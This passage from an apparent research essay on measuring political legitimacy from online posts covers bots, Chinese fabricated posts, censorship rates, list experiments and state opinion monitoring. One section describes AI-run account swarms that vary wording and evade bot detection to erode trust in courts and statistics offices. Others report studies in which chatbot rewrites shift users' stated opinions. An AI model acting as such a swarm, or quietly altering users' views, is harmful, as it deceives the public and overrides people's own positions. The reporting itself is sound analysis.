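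People aren't reliable at spotting bots either. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a mock social network. The 80 bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting suspended. One group of 20 promoted the view that the US government had responded adequately to COVID-19. The 86 active participants reported accounts they suspected, with an F1 of about 0.45. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and the others 0.15, so checks by people working in a foreign language may be especially unreliable. Combining human reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than using either alone.

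In late 2026, an analyst can catch crude automation and copied text but can't reliably estimate *c*. The best option is probably to choose a plausible range for *c* and report the range of real support it implies.

### Fabricated posts in China

The best evidence on a state campaign comes from emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. They came from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. In many of them, workers claimed credit for comments they had posted while posing as ordinary citizens. Journalists had reported on the leak, but King, Pan and Roberts (2017) were the first to analyse it systematically, in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. They used hand coding and text-extraction software to recover 43,757 fabricated posts from 2,341 emails.

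The researchers knew who had written the leaked posts, so they didn't have to guess which accounts were fake. They used the posts to identify similar ones elsewhere, then checked their predictions by surveying the suspected authors. They estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. Scaling up the leaked posts by population alone would give only about 70 million, so the national figure depends heavily on the assumptions used to extrapolate and is less certain than the evidence about what the posts contain.

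The fabricated posts were mostly cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and expressions of gratitude, and almost never argued with anyone. Most observers had believed that the workers who wrote them argued with critics of the government. King and colleagues also sampled 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of being paid commentators. About 65 percent of these posts taunted foreign countries or argued about controversial issues, and only 5 percent were cheerleading. An analyst who had deleted the most argumentative supporters of the government would therefore have removed sincere nationalists and kept the fabricated posts.

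Cheerleading affects some legitimacy scores much more than others, depending on how the posts are labelled. A post celebrating the heroes of the revolution doesn't affirm anyone's right to rule, so its correct label is "no judgement". In the earlier example, 60 posts affirmed an institution's authority and 90 denied it, so the balance among posts with a judgement was −0.20. If the state adds 500 cheerleading posts and the analyst labels them correctly, the balance doesn't change. If a program mistakes their cheerful tone for affirmation, the balance rises to (560 − 90) / 650 = +0.72.

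King and colleagues found that the posts came in coordinated bursts, and they infer that the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to collective action. If so, the cheerful posts would appear just when discontent threatened the government, and a score based on tone could rise during a crisis. The government's censors also delete posts, which would distort the score further.

### Accounts run by language models

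The Zhanggong office needed people to write its posts, and a language model removes most of that labour. Schroeder and colleagues describe the next step as a *malicious AI swarm*, a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a common goal but word their posts differently, adapt to replies, and can work across several platforms with little human supervision.

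Such a swarm would defeat many of the methods above, because its accounts needn't post the same text or post at the same time, and each could use the slang of the community it had joined. Schroeder and colleagues still favour constant monitoring for unusual patterns of coordination, mainly because it makes manipulation more expensive. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements.

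They also describe how a swarm could spread doubt about courts, electoral commissions and statistics offices. The fake posts would lower a legitimacy score directly, as in the formula, and might also lower it by changing some real citizens' minds. Deleting the fake accounts would remove the first effect but not the second, which by then would be a real change in belief.

How much of this already happens is less clear. Deepfakes appeared in campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024, according to Schroeder and colleagues. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an AI-powered botnet that researchers documented in real use, and a simulated one that made standard bot detectors less accurate. The real AI accounts in the test by Trokhymovych and colleagues had posted messages that revealed they were AI, so they represent careless operators better than skilled ones.

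*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of AI-enabled influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, still treated full swarms in October 2026 as something that could plausibly appear soon. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that they are not already in use, because a successful swarm would look like a crowd of citizens.

### Real people who write with AI help

The estimate should include the view of a citizen who asks a chatbot to improve her post about a court, since she is not part of a campaign. But the chatbot's edits may make the post express a slightly different view from her own.

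Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured the difference with 1,501 British adults. Each participant gave their opinion on three political propositions, first as a rating, then as a list of reasons, and finally as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT used one of these three responses to write another paragraph, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

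AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on scales from 0 to 100. Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. In a follow-up, warning writers about the distortions made no reliable difference. The effects were smaller but still present when the AI rewrote a full paragraph instead of starting from a rating.

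With AI help, the odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education category also rose about fivefold, and the odds for a higher income category rose more than fourfold. PoSSUM, Cerina's polling method, weights people by characteristics that a model predicts from their accounts. If polished prose shifts the model's predictions in the same way, the method will put poorer citizens who write with AI in the wrong demographic cells, and weighting can't correct that error.

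A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. But participants with access chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have used it most.

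The two results are compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the model the writer's position on a specific proposal, and its output supported that position. Someone who gives a chatbot only an open question may get a balanced answer. The direction of the error therefore depends on what people type into the chatbot, which an analyst can't see.

Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed the argument even when asked only to correct the grammar. For example, one student had written that "perhaps" America was not ready for these cars, and the edited version dropped the "perhaps".

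Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine language models to improve human posts while preserving their meaning, and found that the rewrites shifted the posts' stance in a consistent direction. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on abortion, feminism and every other topic in the main test except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Most other models showed similar patterns. The main analysis kept only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original, so these shifts would change a graded score but not a simple count of posts for and against.

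They also modelled what happens when people read each other's edited posts and adjust their own opinions. Let λ be how much weight people give to their original opinion, and let 1 − *m* be how strongly the AI pulls each post towards its own position. In the simplest version, where everyone has the same λ and influence between users is balanced:

long-run shift in average opinion = one-off shift from editing × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

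With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. In simulations that used a real Twitter network and assumed 60 percent of users had AI edit their posts, the multiplier reached 8.9 under some settings. Both figures come from a model of how opinions spread, not from observations of real users. If the model is right, a text score would reflect a real change in opinion that the editing software helped cause.

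None of these experiments tested beliefs about legitimacy, but AI editing could obscure them. A chatbot might turn the denial "Their rulings bind nobody" into "These appointments raise serious questions about the court's authority", which might get the label "no judgement".

People already put their names to AI-written political text. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. The share of Swedish motions flagged as AI-written rose from 0.03 percent in the 2021–22 session to 6.5 percent in 2025–26. For UK written statements, the share rose from 0.1 percent in 2021 to 2.1 percent in early 2026. The earliest figure for each country reflects a single false alarm, so false alarms probably can't explain the rise. A keyword search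 for AI terms found no text that disclosed AI use. Politicians and their staff aren't typical of the public, but anyone who uses parliamentary text to track delegitimising language now has to consider that an AI may have softened or sharpened some of it.

A filter for fake accounts will correctly let all of these texts through. The citizen's account is years old, her followers know her, and her posting times don't match those of other accounts. A filter for machine-written text would catch some of her posts, but deleting them would remove a real member of the public. It would also miss a paid commentator who types every word himself.

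The analyst needs to estimate how far AI help shifts the labels. One way would be to recruit a sample of users, have them write about the court with and without their usual chatbot, and compare the labels with what they say they believe. The analyst would have to repeat this as the chatbots changed.

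## Censorship, self-censorship and false support

Fear and censorship keep some genuine opinions out of the data, and under a repressive government most of the missing opinions are critical. A critic may stay silent, praise a ruler she privately rejects, or post what she thinks and have a censor delete it. Fake accounts also add opinions that nobody holds.

### How 60 percent can look like 34

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 600 reject the government's right to rule and 400 accept it. Critics are afraid, so only 30 percent of them post online, compared with 60 percent of supporters. Everyone who posts does so once. Censors then delete 30 percent of the critical posts.

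The critics write 180 posts, of which 126 survive, and the supporters write 240. An analyst with a perfect classifier would find 366 posts and report that 34 percent are critical.

In a second country with no censors and no fear, 344 adults in 1,000 reject the government. There, 36.6 percent of critics and the same percentage of supporters speak, writing 126 critical posts and 240 supportive ones. Both the counts and the share of critical posts match those in the first country, so the analyst can't use them to tell the countries apart. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, and a better classifier wouldn't solve it because the classifier made no mistakes.

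Deletion adds one more factor to the earlier correction for uneven posting rates:

visible odds of criticism = true odds × (critics' speaking rate / supporters' speaking rate) × share of critical posts that survive

In the first country, the ratio of critical to supportive posts is 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.525, so 34 percent of the posts are critical. An analyst can measure only this ratio from the posts. If she learns from another source that censors delete 30 percent of critical posts, she can add back the 54 deleted posts and raise her estimate of the share of critics to 43 percent. To reach the true share of 60 percent, she also has to know that critics are half as likely as supporters to speak.

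Rough limits would still help. Suppose she knows only that censors delete between 20 and 40 percent of critical posts, and that critics are between 0.3 and 1 times as likely to speak as supporters. The true share of critics then lies between 40 and 74 percent. This range is wide, but it excludes the 34 percent she would otherwise have published.

### Preference falsification

False praise is a form of what the economist Timur Kuran called *preference falsification*, and it distorts a score more than silence does. If 60 of the silent critics in the first country post praise for the government, the visible share of criticism drops from 34 to 30 percent. The classifier correctly labels their posts as affirming the government's right to rule, and the wording may not show that the praise is insincere.

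Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments that looked secure fell so suddenly. In his account, each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before they join it. Suppose ten people all reject their ruler. One will speak out even if nobody else does, two will speak out once two others have, and the other seven have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Only the first person speaks out. But if one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one other, that person speaks out too. Two speakers are enough for the third person to join, three are enough for the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken out.

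A text score for this group would jump from 10 to 100 percent criticism within days, although all ten people rejected the ruler throughout. A survey that got honest answers would have shown the opposition in advance, but it wouldn't have predicted when the criticism would spread, because that depended on a small change in one person's courage.

### What censors delete

To measure deletion, researchers have to copy posts before censors reach them and check later which are gone. King, Pan and Roberts did this on nearly 1,400 Chinese sites in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In their data from the first half of 2011, censors removed about 13 percent of posts, mostly within a day.

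They then looked at bursts of discussion about particular events. When an event could bring people together offline, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. It was no higher during bursts about government policy or ordinary news. Censors also removed posts that weren't hostile, including a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt, and posts supporting an environmental activist whom the central government backed. Harsh criticism of officials often stayed up.

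If censors delete the same share of critical and supportive posts, deletion cancels out of the formula and leaves only the difference in speaking rates. In that case, deletion might distort a legitimacy score less than the size of China's censorship system suggests.

However, the 2011 data could not include posts that a site had blocked before publication. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote their own posts, assigned them at random to accounts on 100 sites, and checked from computers around the world which ones appeared. They also set up their own private social media site so they could ask the software company's support staff how to censor it. About two-thirds of the sites held some posts for review before publishing them. The keyword filters that chose these posts worked badly, and human censors corrected the results. This stricter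 test supported the main finding from the 2011 data, that sites censored posts about protests but allowed posts criticising top leaders.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that many of the posts in the 2013 analysis coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked the public to comment on its proposals. Censors may be less tolerant of criticism that the government did not request. Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend stating the thesis more conservatively rather than abandoning it.

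More important for measuring legitimacy, a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals in *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) suggests that challenges to the Communist Party's rule face more censorship than criticism of its performance. Someone who calls a mayor corrupt withdraws specific support, while someone who says the Party has no right to govern makes a judgement about its legitimacy. If censors leave the first kind of post and delete the second, an analyst will undercount the second even if the overall deletion rate for criticism is low. The sample is small, but the finding fits the experiment by King and colleagues better than it first appears to, because censors may allow criticism of a leader but not of the system.

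Censorship may depend on the author as well as the text. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked documents to study which users Chinese platforms report to the government. They found that the content of posts was less relevant than commonly thought, and that efforts at control often focused on who was posting. If so, a single deletion rate applied to all critics would be too low for some and too high for others.

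### Why estimates of the deletion rate disagree

A post can disappear because the platform censored it or because the user deleted it. Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020), in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, distinguished the two on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Over four months in 2018, they collected about 41,000 posts containing sensitive keywords and checked whether each was still there after two days and again after 14. They then queried Weibo's programming interface for the missing posts. The error "permission denied" meant that Weibo had removed the post, and a message that the post did not exist meant that the user had deleted it.

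Weibo had censored only 2.28 percent of the posts. It had censored 4.63 percent of a set of about 20,000 posts from 2012 by users chosen for being sensitive. By contrast, *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (Morrison, 2014) cites earlier research in which 16.25 percent of a random sample of Weibo messages had disappeared, and up to 53 percent of those from some provinces.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A count of all missing messages can include those that users deleted themselves. Ng and colleagues excluded these, but they collected posts through Weibo's search page every five to ten minutes, so they missed any post that Weibo had blocked immediately or hidden from search. Their 2.28 percent is therefore best read as a minimum. Putting it into the formula would barely change the estimated odds of criticism, whereas using 53 percent would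 more than double them.

The timing of collection matters outside China too. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the time of the US Capitol riot, found that the vast majority of deletions happened within two or three days of posting. It recommends checking new posts every hour during the day, because daily checks miss posts that are published and deleted between checks.

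Morrison proposed detecting deletion without copying any posts in advance. He simulated networks of 1,000 users, removed some of the messages between them, and trained a classifier to detect the deletions from the structure of the remaining network. The classifier was about 97 percent accurate when 60 percent of the messages were gone. Real networks are less regular than simulated ones, and even a perfect detector would show only that someone had deleted messages, not whether those messages contained criticism.

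### Training a classifier on censored text

Censorship can also bias the classifier itself. An ordinary classifier learns how common each kind of post is in its training examples, and it needs stronger evidence to assign a rare label. If censors have removed most of the critical posts, the classifier tends to label ambiguous posts as non-critical.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, worked out how large this effect is. Put in terms of criticism, the most accurate classifier calls a post critical if:

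likelihood of its wording among critical posts / likelihood among other posts > share of other posts / share of critical posts

If censors delete a fraction β of the critical posts at random, the right-hand side grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − β). Deleting half the critical posts doubles the evidence needed to classify a post as critical, and deleting 95 percent multiplies it by 20. In one of their examples, where the two kinds of post are equally common before censorship, the best classifier misses 8 percent of the critical ones. By their formula, it misses 12 percent if censors delete half of the critical posts and 36 percent if censors delete 95 percent.

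The remedy is to limit the share of critical posts the classifier may miss, say to 20 percent, instead of minimizing errors overall. The analyst holds back some labelled critical posts, sets the threshold so that the classifier misses no more than about that share of them, and accepts the resulting false alarms. This is called *Neyman-Pearson classification*, after two founders of statistical hypothesis testing. The threshold depends on what critical posts look like, not how common they are, so random deletion doesn't change it.

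Xia and colleagues tried this on 4,579 Weibo posts from Guangdong province that contained words related to strikes. Subject experts had labelled 774 of them as about real strikes, a topic that Chinese censors target heavily. Five ordinary classifiers missed between 67 and 100 percent of the strike posts. With the limit set at 20 percent, the adjusted versions missed between 15 and 20 percent. Censorship may not explain all of the original failure, since ordinary classifiers often do poorly on a category that makes up only a sixth of the data, whether or not censorship made it that small.

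The method requires deletion to be random within each category, so that the surviving critical posts resemble the deleted ones, but the analyst doesn't need to know the deletion rate. Shao's result gives a reason to doubt that deletion is random in this way. If censors remove blunt denials of the Party's right to rule and leave complaints about potholes, the analyst can train the classifier only on the complaints, and it won't learn to recognise the denials.

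The method also cannot recover the true share of critics. It helps the analyst find the critical posts that survived, but estimating how many there were originally still requires the deletion rates. Xia and colleagues think these rates are nearly impossible to estimate in China. The central government changes its priorities, companies comply only partly because they want traffic, and local governments may bribe platform employees to remove embarrassing posts.

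### Asking people indirectly

Survey researchers can use a *list experiment* to estimate how many people give false answers. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements and reports how many of them they agree with, but not which ones. The other group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government." If the first group agrees with 1.50 statements on average and the second with 2.15, the sensitive statement accounts for the difference of 0.65, so about 65 percent of people support the government. If 90 percent say they do when asked directly, the 25-point gap is an estimate of false support.

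Nobody can tell from an answer of "2" what a person thinks of the government. This protection fails for people who agree with all of the statements or none of them, so researchers choose the harmless statements to make both answers rare. The method is also less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group, its margin of error would typically be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question to all 2,000.

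In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four list experiments in an online survey in China. They found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points, and their later published version put the figure at about 25. Their respondents were younger, richer, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population.

Other estimates vary. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares the main studies. One from 2013 found a gap of only 4 points on trust in the national government, but its lists included statements that others could check, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also seen respondents count items on their fingers. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* estimated support at 77 percent for the central government and 67 percent for local government.

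In 2024, Carter, Carter and Schick reported some of the largest gaps between direct answers and list experiments. They used two online surveys from 2020, each of about 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender, income and province to match the census. About 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiments estimated support at between 65 and 70 percent. The statement closest to a legitimacy belief was that China's system of government is best. Between 85 and 89 percent agreed with it when asked directly, compared with just over 50 percent in the list experiments.

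Respondents were even less likely to admit fear when asked directly. About 64 percent said they wouldn't join a protest, but only 8 percent of these, or about 5 percent of the whole sample, gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents indicated that fear would keep them from protesting.

Carter and colleagues treat their estimates of support as upper limits, because respondents may worry about surveillance even when they answer with a number. But list experiments can also underestimate a leader's support, as Timothy Frye and colleagues warned in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023). For example, someone who hurries through a longer list may miss an item without hiding anything. True support for Xi could therefore be above or below 65 to 70 percent, though the underestimate would have to be very large to explain the whole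 gap.

The gaps between direct questions and list experiments are smaller in Russia. In 2015, Frye's team estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 87 percent from direct questions and 80 percent from list experiments. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians online about the war. When asked directly, 71 percent supported it, while the list experiment put support at 61 percent. Supporting a war is not the same as believing in the government's right to rule, and both figures come from an online sample in a country where the penalties for dissent have grown. Still, the list experiment found majority support for the war, so it would be wrong to assume that fear produces most of the support people express under a repressive government.

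### Do posts or surveys suffer more from fear?

These gaps are the best reason not to treat surveys as the truth. A direct survey that overstates support by 25 points is about as inaccurate as the 34 percent estimate in the example above, which missed the true share of critics by 26 points.

Governments also suppress surveys. For *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed Weibo users about censorship through a Chinese survey platform, which took the survey down after two days as politically sensitive. They moved it to a foreign platform, and Weibo suspended two researchers' accounts for sharing the link. Of the 523 Weibo users who gave complete answers, 79 percent said they had experienced censorship and 90 percent said they had censored themselves. Nearly half gave avoiding a police summons as a reason. About two-thirds of the respondents were students, and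 people with a grievance about censorship were presumably more willing to answer, so these percentages don't describe Weibo users in general.

Some evidence suggests that survey respondents in autocracies are less afraid than critics suppose. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people skip questions about their regime with how often they skip harmless political questions. In many autocracies, the difference is no larger than in democracies. The paper also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they were told that the survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. But comparing skipped questions can't distinguish an honest supporter from someone who falsely answers "very satisfied", because it detects only people who refuse to answer.

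Posts have one advantage over survey answers, which is that nobody asked the author a question. A person who distrusts interviewers may say more under a pseudonym on a forum. In most other respects, posts are worse evidence of what people believe. A survey answer goes to one organisation, whereas a post is visible to the author's employer, neighbours and police, and stays attached to an account. Pollsters can also randomise the question to estimate how many people lied, but analysts of posts can't, so they can't measure the error.

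A list experiment can also supply the baseline for a text score where a direct survey is too unreliable. Suppose it shows that 35 percent of adults don't support the government, while only 10 percent of posts are critical. The odds that a post is critical are then about a fifth of the odds that an adult doesn't support the government. That ratio reflects the combined effect of silence, false praise and deletion, and the analyst can use it to correct later scores as long as repression stays the same.

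### Silence from social pressure

People's willingness to speak can change suddenly, as it did on Weibo in April 2022, when the platform began to show each user's province or country next to their posts and comments. For *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, Yang and Xu (2025) had been copying the comments under posts by 165 government and media accounts every five minutes, which caught many comments before censors could remove them. After the change, comments by users in China on posts about local issues fell from an average of 8.21 per post to 0.42, and the share of critical comments also fell.

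Yang and Xu argue that people were more afraid of each other than of the state. Hostile replies about commenters' home regions rose sharply once the tags appeared. People commenting on their own province, where local officials could most easily punish them, soon returned, while people commenting on other provinces stayed away. The argument depends heavily on that recovery, because the initial drop was nearly the same in both groups, at about 92 percent for people commenting on their own province and 93 percent for the others. Fear of the state may have mattered more in the first days than afterwards. Either way, a change in the platform's design made local criticism rarer, and a score based on those comments would have shown a sudden gain in acceptance of local government.

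*Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, uses its title term for withholding genuine views as a precaution against sanctions from fellow citizens. This can happen without a dictatorship. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, cite research in which nearly half of Americans said they censor their opinions online. They asked 390 social media users what they think privately and what they say publicly about six topics, including politics, health and religion, then interviewed 20 people at length. Users were less likely to express an opinion if they had larger audiences or expected less support from them. Those who did express an opinion often adjusted it towards what they thought the group believed.

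These are self-reports from a small sample, and they can't show that a hostile audience causes silence. But the pattern fits an older theory, the *spiral of silence*, in which people who believe they are in the minority speak less, which makes their side look even smaller. The direction of the error depends on the platform. If most users of a platform attack a court, its supporters may keep quiet, and the court will look less accepted than it is. This makes the error harder to predict than under a repressive government, where the analyst can at least guess which side is missing.

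Moderation by private companies may also silence people. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) measures self-censorship after a moderator removes a user's post as:

log (posts afterwards / (posts before + 1))

The 1 stands for the removed post. A user who wrote nine other posts in the weeks before and five in the weeks after scores log (5 / 10) = −0.69. The formula is undefined for users who stop posting altogether, so the analyst has to handle them separately. It also scores a user as zero if they post as often as before but no longer say anything controversial.

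### When suppression provokes criticism

Censorship sometimes increases open criticism. The tags on Weibo were meant partly to discourage hostile users abroad, but overseas comments on posts about international affairs rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post before returning to their old level. When one of Chen's colleagues shared the survey about censorship on Weibo, users filled the comments with complaints about the platform, and more than 300 people completed the survey within hours.

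China blocked Instagram in 2014 during the protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showed in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that the block led millions of users to get software that evades censorship. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Some who had shown no interest in politics began to follow Chinese activists and discuss the protests.

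In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied more than 300 million tweets to see what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The critics posted less dissent after their release, but their followers posted more, including attacks on the ruling family and calls for regime change.

Such reactions do not always occur. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) examines Russian accounts that the platform withheld from users in the European Union after sanctions. Two of them, which mainly addressed audiences elsewhere, kept gaining followers but more slowly than before. And people who protest against an arrest may have rejected the government before it happened.

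In the country from the first example, suppose that an arrest angers critics so much that 60 percent of them speak, the same rate as supporters, while censors still delete 30 percent of what critics write. The visible share of criticism rises from 34 to 51 percent, although critics make up 60 percent of the population both before and after the arrest. The new score is closer to the truth, but an analyst who looks only at the trend will wrongly report that the government has just lost the support of a sixth of the population.

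## Governments that already monitor opinion this way

Some governments already read online posts to find out what the public thinks of them, and they act on what they find. The best-documented case is China, where thousands of government offices pay companies to track what people write about them. These companies track *yuqing*, a Chinese word usually translated as "public opinion". In *Message Control*, a 2020 ChinaFile investigation, the literary scholar Perry Link explains that the word means roughly what the ruled say about things that matter to their rulers. A yuqing report is meant to warn officials of trouble, and it can do that without describing what the whole population believes.

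### How the Chinese system works

ChinaFile studied some 3,100 procurement notices from January 2007 to August 2020, in which Chinese government offices described what they wanted to buy. Propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers, followed by the police, but courts, hospitals, tax offices and universities bought monitoring too. Most wanted to know what people were saying about them in particular. About 40 offices in Beijing each sought their own system.

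Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, traces much of the demand for opinion monitoring in China to a 2016 central directive that made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", bursts of online anger that officials fear will escalate. Ong (2026), in *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, values the monitoring industry at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Many of the suppliers belong to state media, and Wang, Huang and Yin describe consulting as a "third role" for Chinese news organisations, alongside reporting and propaganda.

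Buyers start by specifying what to collect. In 2018, Tibet's highest court asked for a system that would cover at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums. Others named people to watch. The Tianjin disease control centre, for example, wanted to follow 5,000 "sensitive" Weibo accounts.

Software then sorts the posts and raises alarms. One buyer listed five triggers: a large number of reposts, a preset keyword, a post by an influential user, activity on a website with a history of incidents, and a sensitive date such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Some buyers wanted alarms graded by severity. The propaganda department of Liucheng, a county in southern China, wanted "emergency warning and handling" within 15 minutes when a post matched one of its lists.

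People still check the results. The Beijing traffic police asked for at least three analysts to provide round-the-clock cover, and expected 10 to 15 bulletins a day. Officials also receive daily, weekly and monthly reports, and advice in a crisis. In February 2020, Li Wenliang died of COVID-19 after police had punished him for warning about it. Within hours of his death, one company was drafting a report for the central authorities on the public's grief and indignation. The company advised them to acknowledge Li's contribution, respond to people's demands and shut down malicious rumours.

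The notices are good evidence of what officials want to measure, although suppliers may have delivered less than was requested. In 2017, the propaganda department of the city of Fuzhou listed eight kinds of information to monitor, including accidents, protests, views on local policies and anything that affected the city's reputation. Only one, "speech attacking the Party committee system or government departments", comes close to a legitimacy judgement. Even that category would group people who deny the Party's right to rule with people who are furious at the housing office.

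### Language models join the analysts

Suppliers have started building large language models into these products. According to Ohlberg, companies including GoLaxy, which is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek have made their monitoring more effective. This is a sales claim. Ohlberg also found that most systems for posting comments still depended on human operators.

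Models may matter most for monitoring opinion in languages that few censors can read. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* reports that the Chinese government supports research on Uyghur and Tibetan models explicitly to monitor and control what people say online. Uyghur and Tibetan regions already have extensive digital surveillance, which *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes using more than 300,000 procurement records.

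Some people in the business have also used American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The tool would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The user did not run the monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned the user but could not verify that any Chinese agency had used the tool. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reports a group of accounts, probably from China, that sought help designing monitoring systems. These cases are weak evidence of how much the Chinese state relies on such models, because OpenAI describes the 2025 activity as consistent with individual users.

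### A European agency that had to stop

Companies around the world buy similar services, often called *social listening*, to see what customers think of their brands. Democratic governments and international bodies use them too, but the law can restrict what they collect.

The European Asylum Support Office, then an EU agency, monitored social media to produce reports on migration routes, smugglers' offers and what people were saying about EU asylum systems. In 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, temporarily banned the reports because the agency had no legal basis for this monitoring. EU law gives extra protection to data about political opinions. This protection has an exception for information people have clearly made public themselves, but an agency still needs a legal basis to process it.

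A Chinese buyer may face secrecy rules instead. In 2018, the government of Gansu province described its monitoring system as top secret. Such secrecy makes it hard for an outside supervisor to learn that a programme exists and stop it.

### What Weibo posts revealed

This kind of monitoring can work well for some purposes. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) used 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, which they estimate was about 95 percent of all posts on the site. A company had downloaded the posts, checking the most-followed users at least daily and the least-followed weekly, so the data included some posts that censors later removed. Of these posts, 202 million matched a search for about 5,000 political and social keywords.

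The researchers compared the posts with 545 protests, strikes and other large events that Radio Free Asia had covered. For each event, they counted posts with matching keywords by users in the same prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city:

| Event | Posts on a day without one | Posts the day before | Posts on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 2.5 | 48.1 | 167.3 |
| Protest | 4.4 | 54.3 | 62.6 |
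| Violent or direct conflict with the authorities | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Anti-Japan demonstration | 4.5 | 924.6 | 2,036.6 |
| Coal mine accident | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The mine accidents are a check on the method because nobody can announce an accident in advance. Posts about mines did not rise the day before one.

Qin and colleagues then tested a crude alarm that went off whenever anyone in a prefecture used a strike keyword. It went off the day before 115 of 130 strikes. But it also went off on 30 percent of all the days they checked, so a random alarm that went off equally often would have preceded about 39 of the strikes. There were roughly 900 alarms for each listed strike. But the team needed only about two hours to read the posts from the 100 busiest prefecture-days, in which they found 37 strikes, including 14 missing from their list. At that speed, checking three years of alarms for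 the whole country would take 2,080 hours, or about one person's working year.

Officials have acted on warnings of protest in online posts. In May 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government noticed, declared that weekend working days and required students to be in school. A few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000.

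The results on corruption are more mixed. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials later charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who were not. Two to seven months before the charge, the charged officials appeared in an average of 3.9 posts containing a corruption word, compared with 0.4 for the others. A year or more before the charge, the averages already differed, at 4.7 and 1.8.

However, 133 of the 200 had never appeared in such a post two months or more before the government acted. If investigators had looked into everyone with at least one corruption post, they would have picked 192 officials, of whom 67 (35 percent) were later charged. Picking names from the sample at random would have done almost as well, at 29 percent. A single accusation was therefore weak evidence, although the number of accusations was informative.

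### Critics hide and petitioners shout

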